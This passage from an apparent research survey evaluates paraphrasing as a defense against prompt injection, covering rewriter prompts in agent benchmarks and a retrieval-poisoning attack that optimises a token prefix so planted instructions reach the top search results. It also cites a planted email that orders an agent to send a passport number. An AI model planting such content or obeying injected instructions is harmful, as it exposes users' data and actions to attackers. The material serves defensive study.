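The benchmark's one-line prompt doesn't mention that the text might contain instructions. *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) later included it among five defenses tested against a gradient-based attack, and concluded that prompt injection remained a substantial threat despite them. Sultana and colleagues had to replace the same prompt.

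Newer paraphrasing prompts specify what to change and what to keep. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, uses a model to rewrite the agent's input as "neutral, factual information only". The model must copy code, file paths, structured data and numbers exactly. An email's order to send a passport number might then become a statement that the email asks for one, which the agent has less reason to obey. Exact copying should prevent many of the errors that ordinary paraphrasing causes, but an attacker can hide an instruction in the copied parts, such as a comment in a program.

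*No More, No Less* (2026) tests agents that work in a command-line terminal, using the rewriter that Walter and colleagues designed. The rewriter is also prompted to protect code blocks and to turn anything that could pass for an instruction into plain information. This is awkward for terminal agents, because a user may want the agent to follow the installation steps in a file. The rewriter receives the file but not the user's request, so it can't easily tell those steps from an attack.

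### Paraphrasing the search query

An assistant that searches a large collection will read a planted text only if the search finds it. Paraphrasing the user's query is meant to keep the search from finding it, but *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* found that this usually weakened the attack by less than 10%.

In the systems it studied, an embedding model E turns the query and every document into vectors. The system retrieves the five documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. The attacker puts a short string of tokens x in front of the planted instruction D and looks for the string that maximizes

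sim(E(q), E(x + D)),

where q is the expected query and sim is cosine similarity. The search tries 5,000 strings at a time, keeps the best fifth, and makes the next batch more like them. It needs only access to the embedding model, and costs about $0.21 per query with one of OpenAI's. Without the added string, the system never retrieved the planted instruction. With ten added tokens, the instruction reached the top five for 94% of queries, averaged over eleven document collections.

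When the researchers paraphrased each query in five ways, the system still retrieved the planted text more than 90% of the time on eight of the eleven collections. The defense did best on a collection of COVID research, where the rate fell to about 44%.

Optimizing the string for several paraphrases at once raised retrieval from 95.8% to 97.6% on a collection of scientific papers and from 67.9% to 79.1% on web passages. The web result was higher than the 69.8% without paraphrasing.

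Paraphrasing probably helps so little because embedding models are meant to give similar vectors to different wordings of the same question. A question reworded enough to avoid retrieving the planted text might also fail to retrieve the documents the user needs.

Agents often reword a user's query before searching, even when no defense is in place. In a test on a collection of real business emails, a user asked how many deal discrepancies occurred each day and which types were most common, and the agent searched for "deal discrepancies report". Planted emails containing the optimized string still reached the top five results at least 98% of the time. A simpler attack, which copied the user's question into the email, was less reliable and succeeded only 56% of the time on one task.

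The defender could instead paraphrase the documents before the system computes their vectors. This wouldn't delay users, because it would happen before they asked anything, and the system could still show the main model the original text. The researchers didn't test this, but they did mask tokens in the planted documents. Masking ten random tokens had no effect on retrieval, while masking the ten that the attacker had added reduced it noticeably. A paraphraser that dropped the added tokens might therefore help, but many of them are common words such as "business", which a paraphraser might keep.
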